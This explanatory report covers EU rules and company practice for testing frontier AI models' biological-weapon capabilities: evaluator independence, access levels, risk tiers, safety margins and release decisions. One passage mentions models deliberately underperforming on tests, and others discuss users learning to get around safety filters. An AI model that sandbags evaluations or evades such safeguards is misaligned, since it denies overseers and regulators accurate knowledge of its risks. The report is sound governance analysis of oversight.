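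The template will be voluntary, and the group will not certify tests or look at unpublished ones. The template could show that two laboratories used different settings, but as NTI acknowledges, reporting alone can't establish that two tests measure the same ability. Researchers would have to run both tests on the same models and compare the results to establish that.

Developers might make different decisions based on identical results. The group therefore plans an exercise in which its members use the same finding to decide on safeguards, deployment and release. It wants to learn whether members disagree about the evidence, the likely attacker or how much risk is acceptable.

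## Who tests the models besides their developers?

A provider that tests its own model decides how thoroughly to elicit the model's abilities, how to count refusals and where to set the threshold, and a worrying result can stop it from launching the model. Outsiders can check these choices. Signatories of the Code have to engage independent external evaluators, who are qualified testers with no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider. The Commission can also evaluate a model under the AI Act, using its own staff or experts it appoints, even if the provider has not signed the Code.

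### Evaluators engaged by the provider

Under Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's Code, signatories must have outside evaluators test their models for each systemic risk, in addition to running their own evaluations. A provider that hires a firm to test its model's hacking skills therefore still needs an outside evaluator to test its biological capabilities. The outside tests must meet the same standards of rigour and elicitation as the internal ones.

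A provider is exempt from external evaluation if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted reference model. It is also exempt if it has looked for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The search must have started early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and the provider must have promptly notified the evaluators it identified. A provider exempt on this second ground must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

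A call for evaluators that stays open for 20 business days, followed by the 20 business days of testing that the Code gives as an example, takes eight weeks. Negotiating a contract and writing a report add more time. A provider that starts looking for evaluators a month before launch will probably run out of time and can hardly claim that it searched early.

To be adequately qualified, evaluators need significant expertise in the risk and experience in testing models. They must also have appropriate information security and agree to protect any confidential information they need to access. Few organisations are likely to meet all these conditions for biology. A university virology department may never have built software around a model, and a firm that tests models for hacking skills may not employ a virologist. Small and medium-sized providers can ask the AI Office for support.

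The provider may not store or analyse the evaluators' questions or the model's answers without the evaluators' express permission. This keeps private test questions out of the provider's training data.

### Does payment compromise independence?

The Code's glossary, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, also requires evaluators to reach their conclusions free from the provider's control. It mentions contractual safeguards and conflict-of-interest policies as ways to ensure this. Evaluators must also be independent of the provider's subsidiaries and associates.

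This definition doesn't expressly rule out a fee, and it sets no limit on how much of an evaluator's income may come from one provider. An evaluator with an annual income of €2 million can afford to lose a €100,000 contract with the provider whose model it is testing. If the contract is worth €1.5 million, its staff know that they could lose their jobs over an unwelcome report. In the second case the evaluator is surely financially dependent, but the Code doesn't specify where between 5% and 75% of income dependence begins.

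Legislators outside the EU also worry about evaluators' independence. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California enacted two laws on AI evaluators in September 2026. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a State Assembly member who promoted them, pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they test. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the balance of power as lopsided because no uniform rules govern the relationship. The provider chooses the evaluator and can choose another next time. Even an unpaid evaluator may hesitate to criticise a company that gives it early access to new models.

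### Outside biological tests of 2026 models

Outside testers include SecureBio, which tested three of OpenAI's 2026 models for the company before their release: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

SecureBio's access varied by model. GPT-5.5 still refused some requests with the biological content filters off, so SecureBio apparently did not have a fully helpful-only version. For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio also had a variant without safeguards, which it needed to find the capability hidden by the launch version's refusals.

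Under the Code, the appropriate testing time can depend on the method and how new it is. SecureBio had six weekdays with GPT-5.5. That may be enough time to run existing benchmarks, but it is too little to design a new test and check it against human experts, or to run an uplift trial lasting several weeks.

The outside results are still a useful check on OpenAI's. The two organisations got similar scores for GPT-6 Astra on the Virology Capabilities Test, which makes it less likely that OpenAI ran the test badly. The similar scores don't show whether the test itself misses something, because both organisations used it and SecureBio helped to write it.

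### The case for more access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that outside evaluators generally get too little access, information and time. Providers often give them days rather than weeks. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Evaluators can usually question a model and read its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning, but they cannot examine its internal computations. They often cannot verify the information they receive about the model.

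Limited access makes evaluators more likely to miss a dangerous capability. It can also lead them to overestimate one, because they have no time to repeat a surprising result or find its cause. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators need lasting access to the same version of a model if others are to replicate their work. Such access also makes it harder for a developer to publish only its best runs.

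The Code requires "adequate" access, with particular kinds of access "as appropriate", but doesn't specify which kinds a given test needs. Its glossary says an appropriate method may be best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, which they believe correspond to these standards.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Possible use | Standard in the Code |
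|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: questions and answers | Minimal | Minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk | Best practice |
| AL2 | Grey-box: some internal data, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible words | Substantial | Significant jump in capabilities | State of the art |
| AL3 | White-box: all internal computations, and fine-tuning | Comprehensive | Step change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the results | More innovative |

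Measure 3.2 of the Code requires evaluations to be at least state of the art. If Charnock and colleagues have matched the levels correctly, AL1 would not meet that standard for biological tests of a new frontier model, even though it resembles the access many evaluators get today.

For biology, however, the choice of model version may matter more than the level of access. Under this scheme, evaluators who can only ask a helpful-only model questions have black-box access. A virologist would probably learn more from questioning that model for an hour than from seeing the word probabilities of a model that refuses to answer. Deeper access becomes important when evaluators suspect the model of deliberately underperforming, because they may then need to fine-tune it.

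### The providers' security concerns

Providers have reasons to limit evaluators' access. Evaluators with internal data can work out a model's size and parts of its design, which are trade secrets. An organisation that tests models for several companies could carry know-how from one to another without meaning to. And evaluators who study the safety filters learn the filters' weaknesses, so a leak of their notes could help attackers.

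In biology, a helpful-only model, which lacks safeguards against misuse, is itself a hazard. A dishonest evaluator could misuse it, as could someone who stole an honest evaluator's password. The more dangerous the capability being tested, the more harm they could do. The Code's condition that evaluators have appropriate security therefore protects the public as well as the provider's business.

Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely and believe that safeguards used in other industries can address most of the risk. A provider can let evaluators run some analyses through a controlled interface without giving them the model's parameters. It can also issue temporary accounts, log who opens each file, and show the most sensitive documents only in a supervised room. Some newer techniques aren't ready for routine use. For example, a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment that protects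 the secrets of everyone using it, still requires all parties to be online at the same time.

These precautions take up the time of staff who are busy preparing a launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with the evaluators, and using common standards so that the parties do not renegotiate the terms for every model. Both measures would reduce the staff time needed for wider access, but providers could still refuse to grant it.

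### Access after release

Measure 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to a model after it is on the market, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. This access must include the most capable version on the market and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, along with the models' written reasoning where available. Signatories must publish their criteria for assessing applications. They may give fewer evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards and set stricter security conditions for it.

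Evaluators who apply under this measure can choose their own questions and don't have to finish before a launch date. This would suit an eight-week laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, particularly if the provider kept the same version available throughout. But people will already be using the model when the results arrive.

The measure also protects evaluators whose findings embarrass the provider. The provider may use their results only to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and may not train its models on their questions or the answers without permission. It also may not retaliate by legal or technical means, such as suing evaluators or blocking their accounts, provided they do not deliberately disrupt the service or misuse users' data, use their findings as a threat, or pose a significant risk to public safety. This last condition could cause disputes in biology, because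 a serious test of a dangerous capability may look much like an attempt to use it.

Evaluators also have to follow the provider's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. The provider can delay publication by no more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk. A provider could reasonably use that exception to hold back the details of a successful biological test. It would have a weaker case for holding back the score, which contains no instructions an attacker could use.

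### How the AI Office wants to assess evaluators

The AI Office has been building contacts with evaluators since before the Code existed. According to the European Commission, more than 70 organisations took part in a workshop in December 2024. A second workshop followed in April 2025. Participants who agreed joined the office's Network of Evaluators. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations* that members peer-reviewed outside evaluations at the second workshop. The Commission told EU lawmakers that these reviews would inform its later rules on evaluations.

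At an online workshop on 15 July 2026, the AI Office presented a proposal for scoring evaluators on how qualified and independent they are. It had selected 20 organisations to take part, and 19 attended. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published with the workshop report on 21 October 2026, describes the response as positive but with some questions and concerns. Participants suggested clarifications to the scoring system and to its criteria for financial and management independence.

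A scoring system could resolve the question about the evaluator with a €2 million income. A provider would know before signing a contract whether the AI Office was likely to accept its chosen evaluator, and the evaluator would know how much work it could take from one customer. However, the workshop report gives only the office's current views, which may change as the field develops. Its scope is also limited, since the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) stated that the July workshop would not cover the requirements for experts whom the Commission itself appoints.

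### Embedded evaluations

On 27 November 2026 the AI Office invited proposals for another online workshop, to be held in January 2027, on embedded evaluations. The European Commission's *Call for participants* defines these as assessments by qualified independent evaluators who have employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period.

A biologist embedded with the provider could follow a model through its development instead of receiving a nearly finished version for a week. Unlike an evaluator who only exchanges messages with the finished model, they could notice, for example, that an intermediate version did much better at troubleshooting than the final one, and ask the engineers why. They could also see which tests the provider ran but left out of its report.

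The AI Office wants advice on several points that are still open:

- how to recognise evaluators' experience when confidentiality agreements cover much of their past work, and whether a regulator should grade them;
- whether access should extend to models that the provider uses only internally, its training data and its incident records;
- whether an evaluation should be continuous, periodic or for a fixed term, and how to settle disputes about its scope;
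- what evaluators may publish, including any access the provider refused, and when the provider may delay or redact it.

Embedding evaluators gives them more time and access but may make them less independent. People who work alongside a development team for months may come to share its assumptions, and they rely on the company for computers, accounts and information. The AI Office therefore also asks about rotating evaluators and about cooling-off periods before they can move between evaluating a company and working for it. It will have to explain how embedding fits the Code's requirement that evaluators have no operational dependence on the provider.

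California is considering a similar step. Jefferson Public Radio reported that Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend by November 2026 whether the state should require embedded evaluators at the companies developing the most powerful systems.

### The Commission's power to test a model

According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may evaluate a model on two grounds after consulting the AI Board. It may check whether a provider is complying with the Act if the information the Office has requested is insufficient. It may also investigate a model's systemic risks, in particular after a qualified alert from the scientific panel.

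If a provider claims its model is bad at troubleshooting experiments but submits only a handful of test results, the AI Office could run its own test to check the claim. It could also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example when a new kind of biological capability appears, even if the provider had carried out every measure in the Code.

Before asking for access, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. A formal request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and mention the fines for refusing. The office's first formal requests for information, made on 29 August 2026, covered independent external evaluations among other subjects, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

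The Act mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) explains what this access can include. Depending on the evaluation's purpose, the Commission may ask for access to the model's parameters and the infrastructure it runs on, and for the ability to inspect and change the system while it is running. It may ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

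This access goes at least as far as AL3, the highest level that Charnock and colleagues propose. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that could record that access, where necessary to protect the evaluation. The provider then can't collect the test questions or see what the testers are looking for. Outside evaluators under the Code, by contrast, have to rely on the provider's promise not to store or analyse their work.

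Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, welcomed most of these powers in the March draft but wanted the regulation to state explicitly that they cover model versions without safeguards. The adopted text doesn't mention such versions by name, but it refers to employees' access and prohibits constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation. Refusals would be such a constraint in a biological test, so the Commission can probably demand a helpful-only version if one exists.

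Uuk also objected that the draft set no duration for evaluations, and asked for longer periods for models with systemic risk. The adopted rules on access still contain no minimum duration, but the Commission can set the conditions in each case, so it could give its testers much more time than SecureBio had with GPT-5.5.

### Who can test on the Commission's behalf

The Commission may appoint experts through a public call and keep a standing list of those who qualify. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or hire experts through public procurement. When it assesses an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and maintain adequate security. The provider may object to an expert, and the Commission may end an appointment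 if it seriously doubts the expert's independence.

Uuk considers such criteria weaker than those of other EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency, for instance, excludes experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. He also criticised the draft for focusing on contracts, since an evaluator may depend on AI companies for research funding or computing power without a commercial contract. The Commission has since added the declaration of interests he had recommended. A recent contract still doesn't disqualify an expert, because the Commission only has to take it into account.

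A stricter rule would exclude many of the people who know how to do the work. Uuk accepts this, and suggests ignoring past ties until August 2028 so that specialists can move from industry into evaluation. After that date, a conflict of interest with any provider in the 12 months before an evaluation would automatically exclude an expert. Conflicts from between one and three years before the evaluation would count only if they involved the provider being evaluated, and would not necessarily disqualify the expert. For example, someone whose work for OpenAI ended in April 2029 could not evaluate any company's model in January 2030. A year later, they could evaluate Google's model, but the Commission would have to consider their past work before letting them evaluate OpenAI's.

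Uuk's compromise seems reasonable for biology, where evaluators need two rare kinds of expertise. Its weakness is that the Commission's testers would be least independent in the first two years, when the Commission is setting precedents.

### The scientific panel

The Commission appointed the scientific panel in June 2026. The Brussels Times reports that its 60 independent experts serve two-year terms and advise on general-purpose models, systemic risks and evaluation methods. The panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. It can also send a separate alert that a model should be classified as having systemic risk. An alert can prompt an Article 92 evaluation, but the AI Office decides whether to act and can do so without an alert.

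The European Commission's (2025) call for candidates for the scientific panel excluded anyone who was employed by a provider or had a contract with one, either when applying or during the term. This rule is stricter about current contracts than the one for appointed experts. It may have kept some experienced testers off the panel, because outside testers often have agreements with the companies whose models they test. In *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025) argued that the panel needed people who had uncovered models' capabilities and risks from outside the leading companies.

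At least 80% of the panel's 60 members, or 48, must also be nationals of EU or European Free Trade Association countries. Each EU member state should have one to three members, provided it has a suitable candidate and the panel still covers the necessary fields. Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, would have preferred the Commission to choose the leading researchers regardless of nationality.

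The panel's work on biological risk is at an early stage. At its second regular meeting, on 23 November 2026, members discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations and CBRN risks, among other subjects. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* mentions no qualified alert. Members had by then helped draft questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents, but those concerned loss of control rather than biology.

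### The contract for CBRN tests

The AI Office unit that supervises the most advanced models had only 37 staff when its enforcement powers began in August 2026, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian news report that draws on Politico. These staff cover CBRN risks as well as cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. The office relies partly on contractors for specialist work.

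In February 2026, the non-profit AI safety research organisation FAR.AI announced a three-year contract (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). It leads a group that won the first lot of the Commission's tender for technical assistance on AI safety.

| Organisation | Role | Speciality |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | Leader | AI safety research and adversarial testing |
| SecureBio | Partner | Biological threat assessment |
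| SaferAI | Partner | AI governance and risk modelling |
| GovAI | Subcontractor | Threat modelling |
| Nemesys Insights | Subcontractor | CBRN threats |
| Equistamp | Subcontractor | Engineering of evaluations |

The consortium will hold workshops with the AI Office to produce risk models, scenarios and thresholds. It will then fit existing tests into this framework and help standardise how testers report results. It will also test how safe models remain under attack and how much they could help malicious actors, and regularly brief the Commission on new models, incidents and elicitation techniques. The thresholds could be particularly important because each provider currently sets its own.

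SecureBio has four tasks under the contract. It already had a contract with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation for biological evaluations.

SecureBio will supply ready-made tests, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, and write custom tests for threat scenarios that existing ones do not cover. It will also handle quality assurance, including collecting human baselines, and build infrastructure for running the tests consistently. If the AI Office tests every model with the same software and settings, it can compare models more fairly than is possible with developers' own scores.

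Providers already use SecureBio's tests, so if the Commission checks their models with the same ones, it may repeat any mistake in SecureBio's methods. The custom tests would be a better check, especially if providers never see them. Before appointing SecureBio's staff to evaluate an OpenAI model under Article 92, the Commission would also have to consider any contract between SecureBio and OpenAI in the previous year.

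FAR.AI and SecureBio announced plans in February 2026 without giving dates for individual results, so it is unclear how many of the risk models, thresholds and tests the AI Office had received by late 2026. Some of this work may never become public, for the same reasons that developers keep their most sensitive tests private.

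## How do test results become a decision to release?

No EU rule sets a score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. The AI Office's contractors are working on thresholds, but for now each signatory of the Code decides which safeguards each level of biological capability requires. The signatory must set out and justify these levels in its Framework, the standing document on how it assesses and limits systemic risks. It then compares each new model's results with these levels, allows for error, and decides whether to release the model.

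### Lighter tests during development

Under Measure 1.2 of the European Commission's Code, signatories evaluate a model at several points during development. These lighter checks can be simple automated tests. Each signatory chooses the trigger points and explains them in its Framework. It might test after a set amount of time or training computation, or whenever the model gets a new tool or group of users.

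For example, a provider might test the model on the same 200 troubleshooting questions each time its training computation doubles. If the score jumps from 12% to 30% between two checks, the provider should look more closely or bring the full assessment forward. An early warning gives the provider more time to build good filters, which usually takes much longer than running a benchmark. The provider may also have to halt training, because the Code's rule against proceeding with an unacceptable risk covers development as well as release.

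Testing more often can make tests less thorough. Anthropic used to run comprehensive tests every three months. In October 2024, it changed the interval to six months of accumulated improvements after initial training, or a fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as computing power. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the old schedule had led teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. But with a longer interval, a model can improve more before anyone notices.

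The provider completes the full assessment before putting the model on the market. It may reuse earlier work that still fits the model, and it must repeat the process later if it has reason to think its case for releasing the model no longer holds.

### Risk tiers

Measure 4.1 requires signatories to define risk tiers, which are levels of capability or risk that determine the safeguards a model needs. A provider may use other criteria for some systemic risks if tiers are unsuitable, but not for CBRN risks. The tiers must be measurable and defined by the model's capabilities, though the provider may add other measures, such as an estimate of the risk. At least one tier must be above the model's current level, so a provider whose model reaches the highest tier must define a new one.

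A model that reaches a tier can still go on the market if its safeguards are good enough. In its Framework, the provider has to describe in broad terms which safeguards each tier requires. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far, which gives it a reason to start work early on the safeguards that model will need.

The provider has to justify how its tiers keep each risk, and all the risks together, at an acceptable level, but the Code doesn't define "acceptable". One company could decide that filters are enough to publicly release a model that helps biology graduates reproduce a known threat, while another could restrict an equally capable model to vetted laboratories. Both would comply with Measure 4.1 if they could defend their reasoning to the AI Office.

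*How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025) welcomed the tiers because companies would have to decide in advance which capabilities were unacceptable, rather than use their discretion around the time of release. The Code's deadlines only partly ensure this. A signatory must confirm its Framework (complete its internal approval) within four weeks of notifying the Commission of its model and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. For a provider's first model, the tiers therefore probably exist before the final test results do. But the provider can later update its Framework at any time, including between a worrying result and a launch. It must then record how and why it changed the text, and give the AI Office access to the new version within five business days.

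### The developers' biological thresholds

Several developers had published frameworks before the Code existed. Anthropic says that the Code's Frameworks build on its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks first published in 2023. Anthropic deals with legal requirements separately where they go further than the RSP or differ from it. For example, it has published a separate compliance framework for California's law on frontier models. The RSP therefore may not be the document Anthropic uses to comply with the Code, but it is the company's most detailed public statement of its thresholds for biological risk.

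Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since 8 July 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic's model documents call CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 concerns known types of weapon and people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. CB-2 concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of a specialist with expertise that only a few hundred people have. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top universities.

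Other developers' frameworks use different terms. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares eight companies' policies with Measure 4.1. These policies include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. The table describes the thresholds in those two versions alongside Anthropic's.

| Threshold | Capability | Main consequence |
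|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, known types of weapon with serious potential for catastrophe | Filters, vetting of users who need exemptions, continual searches for ways past the safeguards, and security controls |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Can replace scarce, world-leading expertise in developing new weapons | Protections at least as strong, applied to more kinds of use, and advice to policymakers on detecting and responding to the threats |
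| OpenAI, High | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Sufficient safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without human intervention | Sufficient safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift 1 | Gives people with low to medium resources help that adds to expected harm on a severe scale | A documented safety argument, which a company body reviews before general release |

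Anthropic and OpenAI each have one level for models that help novices with known threats and another for models that help experts with new ones, much like the Code's two routes to CBRN harm. Google DeepMind has a single level, so it is less clear from its wording what would change if a model began to help experts with new threats. Mistral AI has signed the Code and must also define tiers for CBRN risk. However, Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish only a summary of their Framework, and only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

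The companies also measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021. For CB-2, Anthropic suggests comparing it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline avoids the problem with Beam's "Limited" rating, whose baseline can rise with every release. But the comparison becomes more hypothetical each year, since nobody can recruit volunteers who have access only to the internet of 2021.

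The companies also differ in the evidence they use. OpenAI sets marks for individual tests, such as 80% on its tacit-knowledge questions, and considers the results together. Google DeepMind sets the alert threshold for its early-warning evaluations below the level that concerns it, so that it can respond before a model reaches that level. Anthropic names no decisive tests in its policy. Its staff write an assessment that draws on evaluations and other evidence, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, make the final decision. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on competitors' models posing similar risks, they also need explicit approval from the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

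### A score just below the threshold

When a provider compares its results with its tiers, it must include a safety margin. The Code gives no formula for this margin, but Measure 4.1 requires it to allow for three kinds of uncertainty: the model may become more capable after the assessment, the tests may have underestimated its capabilities, and users may find ways around the safeguards.

Suppose a provider has built an AI research assistant and tests it with 200 troubleshooting questions. Based on its risk model, the provider has decided that a model that can score 40% would give real help to someone with basic training in biology, and it calls this level tier 2. The new model scores 37%, so without a margin it would remain in tier 1.

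The provider then looks at the test results for its earlier models. Outside evaluators got scores about 3 points higher than the provider's own staff did, because the outside evaluators were better at elicitation. The provider also plans to add a search tool in the autumn, and a similar tool raised the previous model's score by 4 points.

| | Score |
|---|---|
| Result of the provider's own test | 37% |
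| Allowance for weak elicitation | + 3 points |
| Allowance for the planned search tool | + 4 points |
| Best estimate for the product that people will use | 44% |

The best estimate is now above the threshold, even before allowing for chance. With 200 questions, the score has a 95% margin of error of nearly 7 points either way due to chance. To be 95% confident that the finished product stays below 40%, the provider can accept a measured score of at most about 28%. A model that scored 27% would stay in tier 1, but this model scored too high for that and belongs in tier 2.

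Even if the provider cancelled the search tool, the best estimate would still be 40%, so the provider needs the safeguards that its Framework lists for tier 2. METR (2025), an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, has written a template for frameworks under the Code. In this template, the provider compares its risk assessment results with the tiers and then checks its safeguards against the measured level of risk.

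Suppose the Framework allows a public release in tier 2 only if filters stop at least 98% of harmful requests. The provider's new filters stop 99% in tests, but its previous filters also started at 99% and fell to 95% within months as people learned to get around them. Once the provider applies a margin for a similar drop, the new filters no longer meet the 98% requirement.

Under Measure 4.2, the provider may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. If it doesn't, it could withhold the model, release it only to vetted biologists, or improve the filters. It then has to identify, analyse and judge the risks again, since a restricted release or a new filter changes the scenario. The same duties apply if the risk is acceptable today but the provider can foresee that it soon won't be, as would happen here if the search tool were due in a month. For a model already on the market, the options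 include withdrawing or recalling it.

The result depends heavily on the provider's assumptions. If the provider had assumed perfect elicitation and ignored the search tool, its best estimate would have stayed at 37%. A large margin also means that some models that are not dangerous will get strict safeguards, which will block legitimate questions from biologists.

The margin is harder to quantify in practice than in this example. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the models it tested and the point at which a dangerous capability might appear. Anthropic (2026) reports that the company's tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish that buffer, and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. The company dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was not mature enough for it to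 determine precisely how large a buffer should be. Since then it has asked for informal estimates of how further development will affect a model's results. These are easier to produce honestly, but they make it harder for outsiders to check whether the company left a large enough margin.

### Decisions on real models

In 2025, developers began to apply strict safeguards before they had proof that a model needed them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May with protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It had not established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had done with every earlier model.

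OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI defined High capability as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but it treated the product as High and activated the corresponding safeguards. The decision is consistent with the safety margin in the Code, which the Commission had published a week earlier. Under that margin, if tests can't show that a model is below a threshold, the provider acts as if the model has reached it.

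The harder decisions in 2026 concern the upper thresholds. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. These findings are compatible under the current definition of CB-2, because a model can greatly help a skilled team without replacing one of the few hundred people whose expertise the team lacks. CB-1 concerns people with basic training, so between the two thresholds a model can become much more helpful to experts without reaching a new level.

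The definition of CB-2 had changed two weeks before, when version 3.3 of the RSP took effect on 26 May 2026. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification and says in its changelog that it revised the threshold to track the threat more closely. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' documents, compares the two versions. The old wording focused on assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while under the new wording a model reaches the threshold only if it can substitute for world-leading specialists across the whole development of a weapon.

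Under the old wording, a finding of significant uplift for well-resourced groups would have been at least much closer to the threshold. The new definition is more specific, and it names the person whose absence currently stops most groups, so the revision doesn't show that Anthropic changed the threshold to suit the model. But the timing illustrates how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a company has clarified a definition or relaxed it when the company also writes the assessment. Under the Code, Anthropic would also have to apply a safety margin, and so explain why Mythos 5 would still fall short of CB-2 with better tools or better elicitation.

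Crossing CB-2 would have had smaller consequences than the wording might suggest. At that level, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on specific threats. It recommends more for the whole industry, probably including security at about level 4 on RAND's five-level scale, so that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to steal the model. Anthropic commits to those recommendations only if its competitors follow them too.

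Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026, as having reached CB-1 only. The policy provides for ASL-3 protections at that level. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* lists these among the safeguards the company promises to maintain regardless of what its competitors do.

OpenAI's biology results for GPT-6 Astra show why a rule based on a single score would be hard to apply. The model did better than most experts on some troubleshooting tests and worse on another, and its result on the tacit-knowledge questions depended on how OpenAI treated refusals. It would therefore cross the threshold if one high score were enough, but not if it needed a high score on every test.

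These tests mainly measure whether a model could help someone carry out established laboratory work, which is closest to OpenAI's definition of High. The company had already treated a product as High 14 months earlier. The more important question for a model like Astra is how far it is from Critical, and troubleshooting scores are weak evidence of whether it could help an expert create something new. OpenAI also runs protein and DNA design tasks, which are more relevant to this question, but its decision to retire two of them suggests that they are less settled.

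A provider can also make different decisions about the same model for different users, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5.1 for the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted scientists. Measure 4.2 describes this restriction, which lets biologists use capabilities that Anthropic considers too risky for the public. Its safety depends on how well the company vets people and protects their accounts, which capability tests cannot measure.

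### Models that are similar to an older one

Providers release many small updates, and repeating every test for each one would take up experts' time and reveal little. Appendix 2 of the Code therefore lets providers meet fewer requirements for a "similarly safe or safer model". Besides being exempt from outside evaluation, the provider has fewer duties to publish summaries of its assessment. It must still assess the model itself and report to the AI Office.

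To qualify, the provider compares the new model with a safe reference model. Three conditions apply:

- the provider foresees no materially different risk scenario for the new model;
- the new model scores no higher on relevant, state-of-the-art lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk;
- nothing else known about the new model, such as its design, tools or safeguards, suggests a material increase in risk.

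The comparison applies to one risk at a time. An update that makes a model better at programming but not at biology might qualify on CBRN risk and still need outside testing for cyberattack risk. The provider must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and gaps in its information about the reference model.

A reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment, and the AI Office must have received the report on it. Models on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 are exempt. OpenAI could therefore propose o3, released in April 2025, as a reference for a new model with similar biological skills, even though o3 outscored most specialists on the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI would have to argue that there are no other reasonable grounds to consider o3's risks unacceptable, which would be harder given the uplift studies published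 since then.

A provider can use a competitor's model as a reference only if it knows enough about that model. Under the Code, a provider is assumed to know enough if it has all the information it would need to carry out the full assessment itself, including the model's parameters. Access to an open-weight model may not be sufficient, because developers often release the parameters without the details of the training.

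Small increases can also add up. Suppose a reference model scores 20% on a biology test and each of its five successors scores 2 points higher than the one before. If the provider compares each model only with its predecessor, it will consider every increase minor, even though the last model scores 30%. Appendix 2 does not expressly prevent a model that took the lighter route from becoming the next reference model, as long as it has completed the required assessment. Providers could avoid this problem by always comparing new models with the original one.

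If a reference model loses its status, for example because new evidence shows it is more dangerous than the provider thought, the provider has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. Models that relied on the reference model can apparently stay on the market in the meantime, unless the provider has reason to think their risks are unacceptable.

### Are self-set thresholds too vague?

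The most detailed review of companies' frameworks so far, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic's framework highest at 34% and Cohere's lowest at 8%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores.

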